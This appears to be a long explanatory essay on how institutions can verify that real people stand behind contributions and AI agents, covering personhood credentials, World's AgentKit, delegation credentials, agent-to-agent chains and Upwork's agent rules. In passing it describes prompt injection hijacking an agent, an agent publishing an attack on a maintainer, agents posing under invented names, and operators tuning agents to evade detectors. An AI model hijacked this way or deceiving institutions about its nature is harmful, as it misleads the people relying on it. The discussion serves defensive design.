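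Godot restricts what newcomers can send instead of requiring somebody to vouch for them. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests now needs permission before proposing a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code, but can still send bug fixes and improvements to the documentation. A beginner who knows nobody can reach a fourth merge this way, and reviewers get small changes they can read in a few minutes. An agent could reach it too, because Godot bans people who let agents work autonomously but a reviewer still has to recognise the agent.

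## Can people prove that they are real without giving their names?

A beginner who has nobody to vouch for them at a project could show a passport, but some contributors have good reasons not to give their names. William Gosset published his statistics papers as "Student" because his employer, the Guinness brewery, did not let staff publish under their own names. Whoever released the first version of Bitcoin used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and nobody has established who that was. A programmer today may want to keep a hobby from an employer, or keep old work from revealing a former name. Adler and colleagues point out that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments express opinions without fear of retribution. Anonymity also protected whoever used the name Jia Tan to put a backdoor in XZ Utils.

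Other people are willing to identify themselves but cannot. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees in particular may struggle to get either. A project that required passports would exclude these people even if their work was good.

Institutions often don't need a name. A maintainer deciding whether to admit "nightjar7", the pseudonymous programmer, might only want to know that the account belongs to a human who isn't also running ten others. Adler and colleagues propose *personhood credentials* to prove only this.

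### One secret, many pseudonyms

An *issuer*, such as a government, a company or a community, gives each person at most one personhood credential. The issuer also limits the damage from lending and theft, for example by making credentials expire. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to use the credential to link these pseudonyms to one another or to the holder's name, even if the issuer and every service pool their records.

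Suppose the programmer behind nightjar7 applies for one. The issuer checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before. Her phone generates a very long random number, the secret *s*, and calculates a public key from it. The issuer adds that key to its list of valid keys, and *s* stays on her phone. The issuer can record that she has enrolled without recording which key is hers.

When she sends code to the spreadsheet project, her phone combines *s* with the project's name, *v*, to calculate a tag:

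tag = H(*s*, *v*)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so the project cannot work out *s* from the tag. The same inputs always give the same result, so if her tag begins 7f3a today, it will begin 7f3a next year, and the project can count the changes submitted under it or ban it. A journal has a different *v*, so her tag there might begin c019. If the project and the journal compare their records, they see two unrelated numbers.

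The secret *s* must be random. If it were a nine-digit passport number, someone could calculate the tags for all billion possibilities and see which one matched. A random number of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many to try. Her software must also check that *v* belongs to the service asking for the tag. Otherwise the project and the journal could both request a tag for the same *v* and get matching tags.

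Anyone can make up a number and call it a tag, so a person needs to show that hers comes from a secret whose public key is on the issuer's list. But if she showed the key itself, every service would see the same key and could track her.

A *zero-knowledge proof* gets around this by convincing somebody that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend, and you want to convince him that they are different colours without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers should convince him that the colours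 differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Her phone does something similar with mathematics. It proves that she knows a secret matching *some* key on the issuer's list, and that the tag is what H gives for that secret and this project. The project can check this without learning *s*, her key or her name. She cannot produce a second valid tag for the same project, because H gives only one for her secret.

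A service can allow each person several unconnected pseudonyms, up to a limit it sets, by adding a number as another input: H(*s*, *v*, 1), H(*s*, *v*, 2) and so on. This gives people more privacy, but someone who has one pseudonym banned can still use the others.

If the project trusts the issuer, it now has fairly good evidence that she is a real person, and it can hold her accountable to some extent by banning her. It still has no evidence that she has read the code.

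### Agents acting for unnamed people

Adler and colleagues also apply personhood credentials to agents. They imagine TradeHub, an online marketplace where people's AI assistants post listings, negotiate and arrange meetings. Some agents there are openly AI but claim to act for people who may not exist. To avoid collecting everyone's identity documents, TradeHub lets users link their agents to a personhood credential. Buyers can then ignore agents that have no real person behind them.

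If an agent causes harm and its principal does nothing about it, TradeHub can suspend the principal's credential, so the principal temporarily cannot verify any agent there. TradeHub can also tell when several agents belong to the same person. A seller could not easily use five agents to bid up the price of his own bicycle, because all five would lead back to one tag.

TradeHub could make verification voluntary. Adler and colleagues expect people with trustworthy agents to verify them anyway, which would make buyers suspicious of unverified agents. This would work well if every honest person could get a credential. But if many could not, a refugee's honest agent would look as suspicious as a fraudster's, even though no rule excluded it.

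### What a limit costs a deceiver

A per-person limit is only useful if other people's credentials are hard to get. Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" could emerge, where people verify accounts with their own credentials and then hand the accounts to bots. Something similar already happens with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Bots pass them to people, who solve them for a fraction of a cent.

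Suppose a credential rents for *p* dollars a month and a service accepts *k* submissions per person per month. A deceiver who uses the whole allowance pays *p*/*k* dollars in rent per submission. Renting is profitable when *g*, the deceiver's average earnings in dollars per submission before rent, is greater than *p*/*k*. The table uses made-up earnings and a made-up rent of $20 a month.

| Average earnings per submission | *k* = 2 (rent $10 each) | *k* = 20 (rent $1 each) | *k* = 200 (rent 10 cents each) |
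|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents: a trivial change to pad a profile | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred |
| $5: a 1% chance at a $500 bug bounty | Deterred | Profitable | Profitable |
| $500: a 50% chance of selling a paper for $1,000 | Profitable | Profitable | Profitable |

A limit of two submissions per credential would stop people from sending guesses to bug bounties, but a limit of 20 would not. Nothing in the table would stop the paper mill, which would still make a large profit at one paper per credential. The rent on a credential would hardly deter an attacker like Jia Tan, who spent more than two years on a single project.

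Deception is harder on a large scale. To make 10,000 submissions a month under a limit of two per credential, a deceiver would need 5,000 credentials, which would cost $100,000 at this rent. Finding that many willing people would probably push the price up, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

But a deceiver can use the same credential at many services, which makes each submission much cheaper. If each of Kai Gritun's 95 repositories had its own limit of two pull requests, a single $20 rental would allow 190, at about 11 cents each. The scheme would also be harder to notice, because each project would see a different tag and couldn't use it to find the frantic activity elsewhere that made Kai Gritun's account look odd. GitHub could fix this by giving each credential one tag for the whole site and counting submissions across all its projects. nightjar7 would lose little privacy, since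 her account name already connects her work on different projects.

Bans make renting more expensive. If a service catches half of all bad submissions and immediately bans the tag behind each, a rented credential will last about two submissions on average, even if the official limit is 200. Each submission then costs about $10 in rent. So a service that is good at recognising bad work can set a generous limit for everyone else. But the ban applies to the lender, who loses nothing if they never planned to contribute to the project.

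Adler and colleagues suggest discouraging renting with short expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. These measures would probably push the rent above $20, but a holder who cooperates with the renter can still renew the credential or pass the checks, as happens with rented identities in remote work.

The mathematics also can't show whether the holder is willing. A violent partner, or an employer who has taken workers' phones, could force someone to verify an account, and a face scan would succeed. Victims need a quick way to cancel a stolen credential and get another. Adler and colleagues note that this also makes theft less rewarding. But if replacement is too easy, people can pretend to have lost their credentials and collect several.

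### What a limit would have changed at Moltbook

When Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted worldwide attention in early 2026, it had no limit on how many agents a person could register, so anyone could create millions with a simple loop of code. People could also post while pretending to be agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read the site's entire database. It listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or around 88 agents per owner, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

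If Moltbook had allowed five agents per person, those 17,000 owners could have had at most 85,000 agents, less than 6% of the 1.5 million it advertised. Reaching 1.5 million would have taken 300,000 people. Renting the missing 283,000 credentials at $20 each would have cost almost $5.7 million.

There may have been fewer than 17,000 people involved. The owners in the database were accounts, and there is no evidence that each belonged to a different person. The average number of agents per owner is also a poor guide to how many a typical owner had, since most might have had one while a few had thousands.

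A limit would have made Moltbook's numbers more accurate, but it would not have shown whether a person or an agent wrote a particular post. It also would not have kept each agent under its owner's control, because the database exposed the tokens that agents used to prove who they were. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with a valid token could act as the agent it belonged to.

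### Governments as issuers

Governments already keep registers of births, taxpayers and passports, which help them avoid giving anyone two credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest building on these, and mention that the Canadian province of British Columbia already issues something similar.

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that stores official credentials and lets people share only part of one, for example that they are over 18. Adler and colleagues list it among the projects that aim to reveal as little as possible. But someone who hides their name may still be traceable. If a wallet shows the same government signature to the spreadsheet project and the journal, the two can tell that they are dealing with the same person, and the government may be able to tell them who it is. To be a full personhood credential,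 a wallet would also need to use a different pseudonym for each service, with no way for even the government to link them.

Governments may also misuse the power to issue credentials. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, who may need pseudonyms more than anyone. It could also order services to hand over their records, and Adler and colleagues say a fully private system must protect its users even then.

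Organisations other than governments can issue credentials based on government documents. Many passports contain a chip with data that the government has signed, so a company could check the passport and issue an anonymous credential without the government's involvement. This could help a dissident who already has a passport, but not someone without documents.

Private issuers have to satisfy regulators in each country. Yoti, a British company, offers an app for proving identity or age. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reported that Yoti would withdraw the app there after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would get no updates, and an appeal could bring it back. If a project had accepted only Yoti's credential, new contributors in Spain would have been unable to join.

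### World and its tools for agents

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb instead of checking their documents. The system then checks whether the same person has enrolled before. Nearly everyone has irises, so this method can include people without a passport. World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. By March 2026 it reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026). That is about one person in 450 worldwide, so a project that accepted only this proof would exclude almost everybody.

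Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which develops World's technology. Three people who worked at OpenAI were among those who co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, and the paper thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for contributing to its ideas. It states that it does not endorse World or any other system.

In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which links AI agents to verified people. According to documentation from Browserbase, a company that provides web browsers for agents, the operator passes an Orb check and then registers a wallet (an account on a blockchain) in a directory called AgentBook. When the agent contacts a service, it signs its request with the wallet's key. The service then looks up the wallet, which shows that a verified person authorised the agent but not who that person is. World has since opened AgentKit to individuals who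 use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained.

AgentLair (2026), a small email service for agents, describes using AgentKit to give each verified person's agents three free emails before charging one cent per email. The limit should work very well, because nobody would buy a $20 credential to save three cents. But a journal has much more to lose from a false submission, and a paper mill has much more to gain.

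AgentKit may also be less private than the tags H(*s*, *v*). If an agent shows two services the same wallet address, they can link it to the same person. Its operator could avoid this by using separate wallets, if AgentBook does not connect them.

In April, World announced a new version of its credential that lets users replace lost keys, and said that the software company Okta planned a product to check whether a human stands behind an agent. Together, the two would make it possible to limit agent traffic per person. The announcement mostly packaged ideas World had introduced earlier, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In October, World launched tools for banks, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

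The new version is also meant to offer tags that people use only once. These are harder to track, but a project cannot keep someone out by banning a tag that will never appear again. It would need another way to recognise the person.

### Why regulators have stopped iris scans

World has given people cryptocurrency tokens for having their eyes scanned, and several regulators have objected. Bavaria's regulator ordered it to delete data in December 2024, according to OECD's *Worldcoin's iris-scanning AI halted over GDPR privacy breaches* (2024). Brazil's regulator upheld its ban in August 2025 because of unresolved risks to privacy and consent, especially for vulnerable people, according to OECD's *Brazil Maintains Ban on Iris Scan Payments Amid AI Privacy Concerns* (2025). The Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders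 company to delete data* also lists bans in Indonesia and Kenya.

In November 2025, Thailand ordered World to stop collecting iris data and delete the records of 1.2 million people. The Thai regulator found that people's consent was not free because they received tokens in return, according to The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records*. World could answer this objection by no longer paying people.

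The regulator's other objection, that World seemed to be using the scans to identify people, is harder to answer. World had said that the scans only checked whether someone was human, but the system refused to scan the same person twice, which suggested to the regulator that the data had a second use. A biometric issuer cannot limit people to one credential each unless it can recognise those who come back. It can scramble the data and store it separately from names, but it has to keep something to compare with new scans. If World deletes everything about those 1.2 million people, it can no longer tell whether they have enrolled before.

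### Who controls the issuer?

An issuer could also cheat by secretly creating a thousand credentials for people who do not exist and using them to flood a service. The privacy protections would make this hard to detect, because nobody can trace a tag back to a person. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published code and a choice of issuers.

Having several issuers also helps people who have been rejected by one of them. But it weakens the limit, because someone with credentials from four issuers can submit four times as much to a service that accepts them all. Adler and colleagues think this is a reasonable compromise, since four is still far fewer than the thousands of accounts an operator can create today.

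World says it is becoming less centralised. One of its engineers explains in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that other companies can now build their own apps for using a World ID. This does not give people the Orb has wrongly rejected another way to enrol.

Issuers also need money to operate. The World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its tokens (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Investors who hold those tokens may care more about rapid growth than careful enrolment. Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June (TechSpot, 2026, *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers*). A journal that relied on World alone would need another plan in case World ran out of money.

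Commercial priorities also affect who can enrol. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reports that World plans to concentrate on a few cities, including San Francisco and New York, and on places in Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, while reducing its physical presence elsewhere. Many people without identity documents live far from these places.

Communities can issue credentials without an Orb or a passport by having members vouch for people, as the Linux kernel's developers may do. These schemes are good at showing that somebody exists but less good at showing that they have only one credential. Someone active in both a chess club and a software project could get vouched for separately in each. These schemes have also been small. Proof of Humanity, for example, had about 17,000 members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues.

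To avoid excluding people, Adler and colleagues suggest keeping the basic service open to everyone and requiring credentials only for extras. A software project could let anyone have one pull request open at a time and let people with a credential have three. A beginner without a credential could still contribute, but more slowly. However, each fake account could also have one pull request open, so maintainers would still have to deal with pull requests from fake accounts.

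### When a ban is not enough

If MJ Rathbun's operator had needed a personhood credential to contribute to matplotlib, the project could have banned that person's tag. The operator could not have got around the ban by opening another account or starting another agent. This would have helped the maintainers but done little for Scott Shambaugh. The agent published its attack on its own blog, where matplotlib's ban would have had no effect, and Shambaugh could not have used the tag to find out whom to ask for a correction.

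Adler and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who wants to sue over harm caused by an agent usually has to identify its principal, and that a personhood credential does not do this. They argue that the threat of suspension still gives principals a reason to supervise their agents, and that services can ask for more information when they need to know exactly who is responsible.

Cryptographers have designed credentials that let a chosen authority, such as a court, uncover the holder's identity. Such a credential might have helped Shambaugh find the operator. But it would also make the holder traceable, which could endanger dissidents, who may have more to fear from a court than from anyone else.

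Institutions could instead ask for more evidence where the risk is greater, as STM recommends to journals. An anonymous credential may be enough for someone who sends a forty-line fix that a maintainer will read, but not for someone who wants to merge code without review.

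## Can an AI agent carry proof of the person it acts for?

World's AgentKit can show a service that a verified person stands behind an agent. A journal that receives a manuscript from that agent also needs to know whether the person allowed this submission, and whether the program sending it is the one they authorised.

The second of these is hard to establish because an agent has no fixed physical features, such as a face, to check. A passport check works because a person has one body, which changes slowly. An agent consists of a model, some instructions, perhaps a stored memory and the credentials for a few accounts, and its operator can change any of these within minutes. MJ Rathbun's operator moved it between models from several companies while it kept the same name. An operator can also restart an agent with an empty memory or run a thousand copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues conclude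 that an agent has nothing stable to attach a lasting identity to.

Suppose Alice, a marine biologist, runs two copies of the same agent. One of them opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions, and follows them. Security researchers call this a *prompt injection*. The two copies still share a model, a name and an owner, but a journal should now trust only the copy that didn't follow the attacker's instructions.

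### From naming agents to delegating authority

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving a separate ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an investigator can use to find the records of one particular Boeing 747. An investigator might similarly use an instance's ID to find the company running it, any earlier incidents and the instance that created it. Existing labels are not specific enough for this. Alice's account on the journal's website, for example, does not distinguish her two agents from each other or from Alice.

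Chan and colleagues describe three ways to cheat such a system. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the journal, make up an ID and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to his own agent.

Even if nobody could fake the agent's ID, the journal would not know from it what Alice had allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a statement that the user signs to delegate a task. A service that receives this statement can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. Because the signature is the user's own, the scheme can work whether a company runs the agent or Alice runs it on her laptop.

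By July 2026 the idea had appeared in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report with contributors from universities, AI companies and governments. Under its principle of "traceable identity", each agent should have a unique identifier and credentials that list what it may do, expire after a set time and cannot be passed on by the agent. Other parties could then check whom they are dealing with, trace an agent's actions afterwards and intervene if it malfunctions. The report describes its findings as exploratory. Much of the agreement it identifies is among official guidance documents and companies' descriptions of their own products, which are weaker evidence than a record of the principle working in practice.

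### One manuscript, one journal, one day

Suppose Alice has finished a paper about seagrass and is about to spend a day on a boat. She wants her agent to submit the paper to a journal that accepts delegation credentials. Her software prepares one with these fields:

| Field | What Alice's credential states |
|---|---|
| Principal | Alice Moreau, whose university confirms that this public key is hers |
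| Agent | The running agent whose public key begins 91c4 |
| Permitted action | Submit one new manuscript |
| Recipient | This journal's submission site |
| Validity | From 09:00 on Tuesday to 09:00 on Wednesday |
| Manuscript | The file whose fingerprint begins e80b |
| Cancellation | Serial number 5512, and the address of the university's list of cancelled credentials |

The manuscript's *fingerprint* is a short code that software calculates from the whole file with a one-way function. If anyone changes a single comma, the fingerprint changes completely. Alice looks over the fields and signs the credential with her secret key.

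When the agent contacts the journal, the journal's software makes seven checks:

1. *Signature.* It checks that Alice's key signed the credential and that her university says the key is hers. This comes first because the other fields are worthless if somebody else could have written them.
2. *Agent.* It sends the agent a new random number to sign. Somebody who has copied the credential but not the agent's secret key will fail here.
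3. *Recipient.* It checks that the credential names this journal, so that a dishonest journal cannot take Alice's credential and reuse it elsewhere.
4. *Time.* It checks that the credential has started and has not expired.
5. *Action.* It checks that the agent is trying to submit a new manuscript. The same credential would not let the agent withdraw an old paper or review someone else's.
6. *Manuscript.* It calculates the fingerprint of the uploaded file and compares it with the one Alice signed.
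7. *Cancellation and reuse.* It looks up serial number 5512 in the university's list, then in its own record of credentials that agents have already used.

A computer can run all seven checks in about a second. If they all succeed, the journal has strong evidence that Alice's key authorised this agent to send this file. Its evidence that Alice exists, and its chances of reaching her later, depend on how well her university identified her. South and colleagues say the link to the principal could be as simple as an email account, which would be much weaker evidence. A principal who wants to stay unnamed could use a personhood credential instead. None of the checks shows that Alice read the paper before signing.

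The fingerprint makes the credential much safer but less convenient. If the journal's website rejects the file because the references are in the wrong style, the agent cannot fix them and resubmit, since the corrected file would have a different fingerprint. It would have to ask Alice for a new credential while she is at sea. If she left the fingerprint out, she would be authorising the agent to submit any paper in her name. South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without looking, so asking Alice about every small change could also make her signature less meaningful.

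If Alice only told the agent to submit this paper and do nothing else, the agent might misread the instruction, or a prompt injection might override it, and the journal would never know what she had said. A credential lets the journal enforce her limits itself. If an attacker took control of the agent on Tuesday afternoon and made it try to submit a different paper, the sixth check would stop it.

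Most people would not want to fill in such fields by hand. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the permission in ordinary language, a model turn it into precise rules, and the user then approve those rules. This works well for things a computer can list, such as files, websites and accounts. It works less well for open-ended tasks, because an instruction like "deal with the reviewers' comments" is harder to turn into a rule than "submit this file".

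### Cancelling a credential

At noon on Tuesday, Alice realises that she has mislabelled a column of data. She tells her university's server to cancel credential 5512, and the journal will now refuse that credential. But if the agent had already submitted the paper at eleven, the cancellation comes too late, and she has to write to the journal to withdraw the paper, as any author would.

How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on how the journal checks for it. If the journal's software contacts the university about every submission, the cancellation takes effect immediately, but the university learns when and where Alice submits her papers, and the journal has to decide what to do when the university's server is down. If the software instead downloads the list of cancellations once an hour, the credential could still work for up to an hour after Alice cancels it. Alice could also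 make the credential valid for only 15 minutes, which would leave little time for misuse, but the agent might not finish the journal's forms before it expires.

Somebody who stole the agent's secret key along with the credential would pass every check. This is a realistic danger, since a person who copies an agent may copy its keys too. Singapore AISI describes a Google service that reduces the danger by tying an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so that they do not work elsewhere. Here the thief could only submit Alice's own paper for her, because the credential allows one submission of one file to one journal. A stolen password would be far worse, since it would give the thief access to everything in her account.

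Changing the agent's model would not affect the credential, because the key would stay the same. This matters little if the permission lasts a day, but if Alice gave the agent permission to submit her papers for a year, she might judge it reliable in January and be using a much less careful model by June. Singapore AISI therefore recommends that organisations recheck an agent after a significant change to its model.

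### When the agent hands work to another agent

Suppose Alice's agent passes the job to a second agent that specialises in journ
submission forms. It could give the second agent its secret key, but the journal then couldn't tell the two apart. If the second agent did something wrong, the records would attribute it to the first.

A better way is for the first agent to sign a second credential that names the second agent and refers to Alice's original. The second agent shows both credentials to the journal. The journal then checks Alice's signature on the original, the first agent's signature on the new one, and that the second agent can sign a random number. It also checks that Alice allowed her agent to delegate. Her credential in the table has no field for this, so she would need to add one.

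At each step, an agent may pass on only permissions it holds, and the new credential must expire no later than the agent's own. For example, Alice's agent could let a second agent upload the file until noon, but could not let it withdraw other papers or keep trying until Thursday. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires the receiving service to check the whole delegation chain and forbids agents from passing on more permissions than they have. It also allows services to limit the chain's length.

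If Alice cancels her credential, everything that depends on it stops working. If somebody cancels only the second credential, the first agent can still submit the paper or delegate the job to a third agent. The journal therefore has to check every credential in the chain for cancellation. If each check in a chain of five credentials depends on a different server, and each server is available 99% of the time, all five will be available about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). About one honest submission in twenty would have to wait or go through without a full check.

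The journal also has to count submissions under Alice's original credential. If it counted them by agent, an agent with permission to make one submission could start fifty helpers and give each the same permission.

OAuth, the main standard for giving one program limited access to an account in another, handles a single delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying longer chains, in which one agent delegates to another. A chain can also be valid even though part of the original instruction has been lost. Alice might ask her agent for a careful reply to each reviewer, her agent might ask a second agent for replies to the reviewers, and the second might ask a third to fill in the reply boxes. Each agent has permission to reply, but Alice's agent didn't pass on her request for care.

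### Three technical routes

"Log in with Google" buttons use OAuth together with *OpenID Connect*. With OpenID Connect, a provider such as Google or a university sends a website a signed statement, called an ID token, about who has logged in. With OAuth, a user can let a calendar app read their flight bookings from an airline without giving it their airline password. South and colleagues would keep the user's ID token and add two more tokens, one describing the agent and one in which the user delegates the task. Many websites already have software that handles such tokens, so this is probably the easiest route for a journal, but one provider is involved in many of a person's dealings and may be able to log them.

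*Verifiable credentials* reduce this dependence. Alice would keep signed statements from her university and others in a phone wallet like the EU's, and show each service only the parts it needs. She could also use *decentralised identifiers*, which she creates with her own keys instead of receiving them from a provider. South and colleagues note that such a system would have to reproduce features OpenID Connect already has, including large-scale renewal and cancellation of credentials. They expect that combining the two will often be most practical.

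*Signed web requests* address the narrower problem of how websites can tell a well-known company's bots from impostors using its name. The company publishes its agents' public keys at a standard address on its website. Whenever one of its agents requests a page, it signs the request and includes the key's location. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Major and Meunier, 2025) also includes a single-use number, so that somebody who intercepts a request cannot send it again. Alice would not have to do anything. But the signature identifies the company that runs the agent, so the journal might learn that the manuscript came from ChatGPT's agent without learning whose manuscript it was.

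| Route | What the journal learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | Which account the agent acts for and what it may do | In wide use for people and apps; extensions for agents are still proposals |
| Verifiable credentials | Whatever signed facts Alice chooses to show | A standard format exists; no settled way to use it for agents |
| Signed web requests | Which company runs the agent | In use at some companies; the rules for bots are still a draft |

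According to Singapore AISI, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs all its web requests, and the internet company Cloudflare checks such signatures for the websites it protects. Both rely on a finished standard for signing web requests, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is still deciding how bots should use it. The current proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is a working-group draft from September 2026 that expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

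The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, it asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. NIST has since published a summary of the replies and now accepts comments on a rolling basis (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The February paper consists mostly of questions and has no instructions for a journal to follow.

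Singapore AISI recounts that the OpenID Foundation, which is responsible for OpenID Connect, argued in a 2025 paper that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and explicitly show that they act on the user's behalf. Otsuka and colleagues agree that the proposal addresses a real problem, but doubt that the foundation's method of asking people for consent can keep up, because agents can produce requests much faster than anyone can read them.

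China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up who developed an agent and what it can do. This might help a journal find the company behind an agent, but the journal would still need evidence from Alice that she had authorised the submission.

### How Upwork lets agents in

The freelance marketplace Upwork offers a simple form of delegation. On 10 August, Upwork (2026) opened an official connection for AI agents to all clients and freelancers, saying it had noticed agents trying to log in on their users' behalf that year. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI tools to other services. A freelancer can connect a tool such as Claude or ChatGPT to their Upwork account and ask it to find jobs or prepare proposals.

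Upwork had first tested the connection with a limited group. The terms for this test took effect on 30 June and divided agents' actions into three categories, according to *Change record CA-C-003368* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Agents could search for jobs and view profiles without asking. They could draft proposals, messages and job posts, but the user had to confirm each one before it was sent. Only the user could sign a contract or move money, and only while logged in on Upwork's own website. A week later Upwork renumbered the terms without changing their substance, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record CA-C-003532* (2026).

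These limits largely remained in place after the public launch. According to Upwork's help page on Claude, Claude prepares most actions as drafts for users to approve. Users have to go to upwork.com to accept an offer, pay for work or change a contract's weekly limit on hours.

Approving each draft serves much the same purpose as the fingerprint in Alice's credential, since the user agrees to a particular text. But the user approves the draft inside Claude, so Upwork has to rely on Claude to show it accurately and wait for a real answer. Upwork keeps contracts and payments on its own website, where it can check the login itself. This seems sensible, since a bad payment can empty an account, which is worse than wasting a client's time with a bad proposal. The overall permission is still much broader than Alice's, because it covers many actions and, under the test terms, lasted until the user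 revoked it.

The test terms also required an AI label on anything an agent wrote for other users to see, and prohibited users from hiding it. Upwork's help page on Claude does not mention a label, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies. If clients prefer unlabelled proposals, the rule puts freelancers who connect an agent openly at a disadvantage to those who avoid the label by copying the same proposal from a chatbot and pasting it into Upwork by hand.

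Upwork's MCP beta terms made users responsible for everything their agents did, as if the users had done it themselves. ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta user liability capped at $10* quotes a clause that limited Upwork's own liability to each user to $10. The terms give a client an account holder to complain about. But if the account holder has rented out their identity, the agent's connection will still be valid, and the complaint will reach only the account holder.

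### Agents that show no credential

All these systems depend on the person behind the agent choosing to declare it. Alice could instead give the agent her password, or let it use a browser where she has already logged in. The journal would see Alice's usual account on her usual computer and have no reason to ask for a credential. The absence of a credential is therefore very weak evidence that no agent is involved, even though a valid one is good evidence that an agent is acting for Alice.

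Many people who run agents this way are not trying to deceive anyone, and some might switch to separate credentials if the software made it easy, but someone who wanted to deceive would not. Kai Gritun's operator had no reason to reveal on GitHub that the account belonged to an agent, and the agent in the AI Security Institute's test used the names of people who did not exist. A project that accepted delegation credentials but also took ordinary contributions would have treated both as human.

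An institution could refuse all unsigned automated submissions. Upwork already has a similar rule. Its page *Use bots and other automation properly* says that unapproved automation leads to a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block, depending on severity. It also lists scripts that reuse a login from somebody's browser as a reason accounts get flagged, and an undeclared agent might get in this way.

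This works well on an interface that only programs use, because the institution can require a key from every caller. On a website for people, the institution first has to detect the automation. Upwork's definition covers tools that send requests or collect data automatically, or that act faster or more often than a person could. An agent that pauses to read each page and types at an ordinary speed would still break the rule but be much harder to catch. Upwork also warns that harmless browser extensions, such as ones that refresh a page on a timer, can get a user suspended, and it makes no exceptions for them.

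Even a fairly accurate detector would block many honest people. Suppose a journal receives 900 submissions from people and 100 from undeclared agents. If its detector catches 60% of the agents and wrongly flags 3% of the people, it will block 60 agents and 27 people, so nearly a third of those blocked will be people. The other 40 agents will get through. Some of the people blocked might be disabled researchers whose assistive software clicks and types for them. The agents' operators can also adjust the agents' behaviour after each failure until the detector no longer flags them.

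Chan and colleagues offer a more hopeful comparison with HTTPS, the system that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website. HTTPS became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers and search engines pushed websites to adopt it. Agent credentials could spread the same way if large platforms favoured agents that had them. But a journal often cannot tell that an agent lacks a credential, because an agent without one looks like a person, whereas a browser can always tell when a website lacks HTTPS and warn the user.

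The journal could avoid this problem by requiring a signature from everyone, human or not. But an agent that controlled Alice's laptop could use any key stored there. Alice could keep her key on a separate device that works only when she touches it, but then the agent couldn't work without her, which was her reason for using an agent.

A milder policy might achieve more. Chan and colleagues recommend letting AI systems without IDs keep using services, and suggest slowing them down where the stakes are high, such as in financial transactions. A software project could allow more open pull requests to an agent with a credential from an identified principal, just as it might to a person with a personhood credential. Honest operators would then gain by declaring their agents. The project would also learn which agents' work was worth reading, because each agent's record would be separate from its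 operator's. But the project would have to judge declared agents' work fairly, because if it closed all their pull requests unread, their operators would soon go back to using their own accounts.

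## Can anyone show that the named person read and approved the work?

Alice's delegation credential shows a journal that her key authorised an agent to submit one particular file, but not that she opened the file. Passwords and signatures are also evidence of authority but not of acceptance, so an institution that wants to know whether the named person read the work needs other evidence.

### What a sign-off certifies

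The easiest evidence to provide is a declaration. Contributors to the Linux kernel end the description of each change with "Signed-off-by", their name and their email address. The line refers to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin* (2006). The contributor certifies either that they wrote at least part of the change and may submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that somebody who certified the same things gave it to them and they have not modified it. They also agree that the public record of the contribution, including their name, will be kept indefinitely.

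The certificate does not mention reading, testing or understanding the code. Someone who received a patch from a colleague could truthfully sign the certificate without opening the patch.

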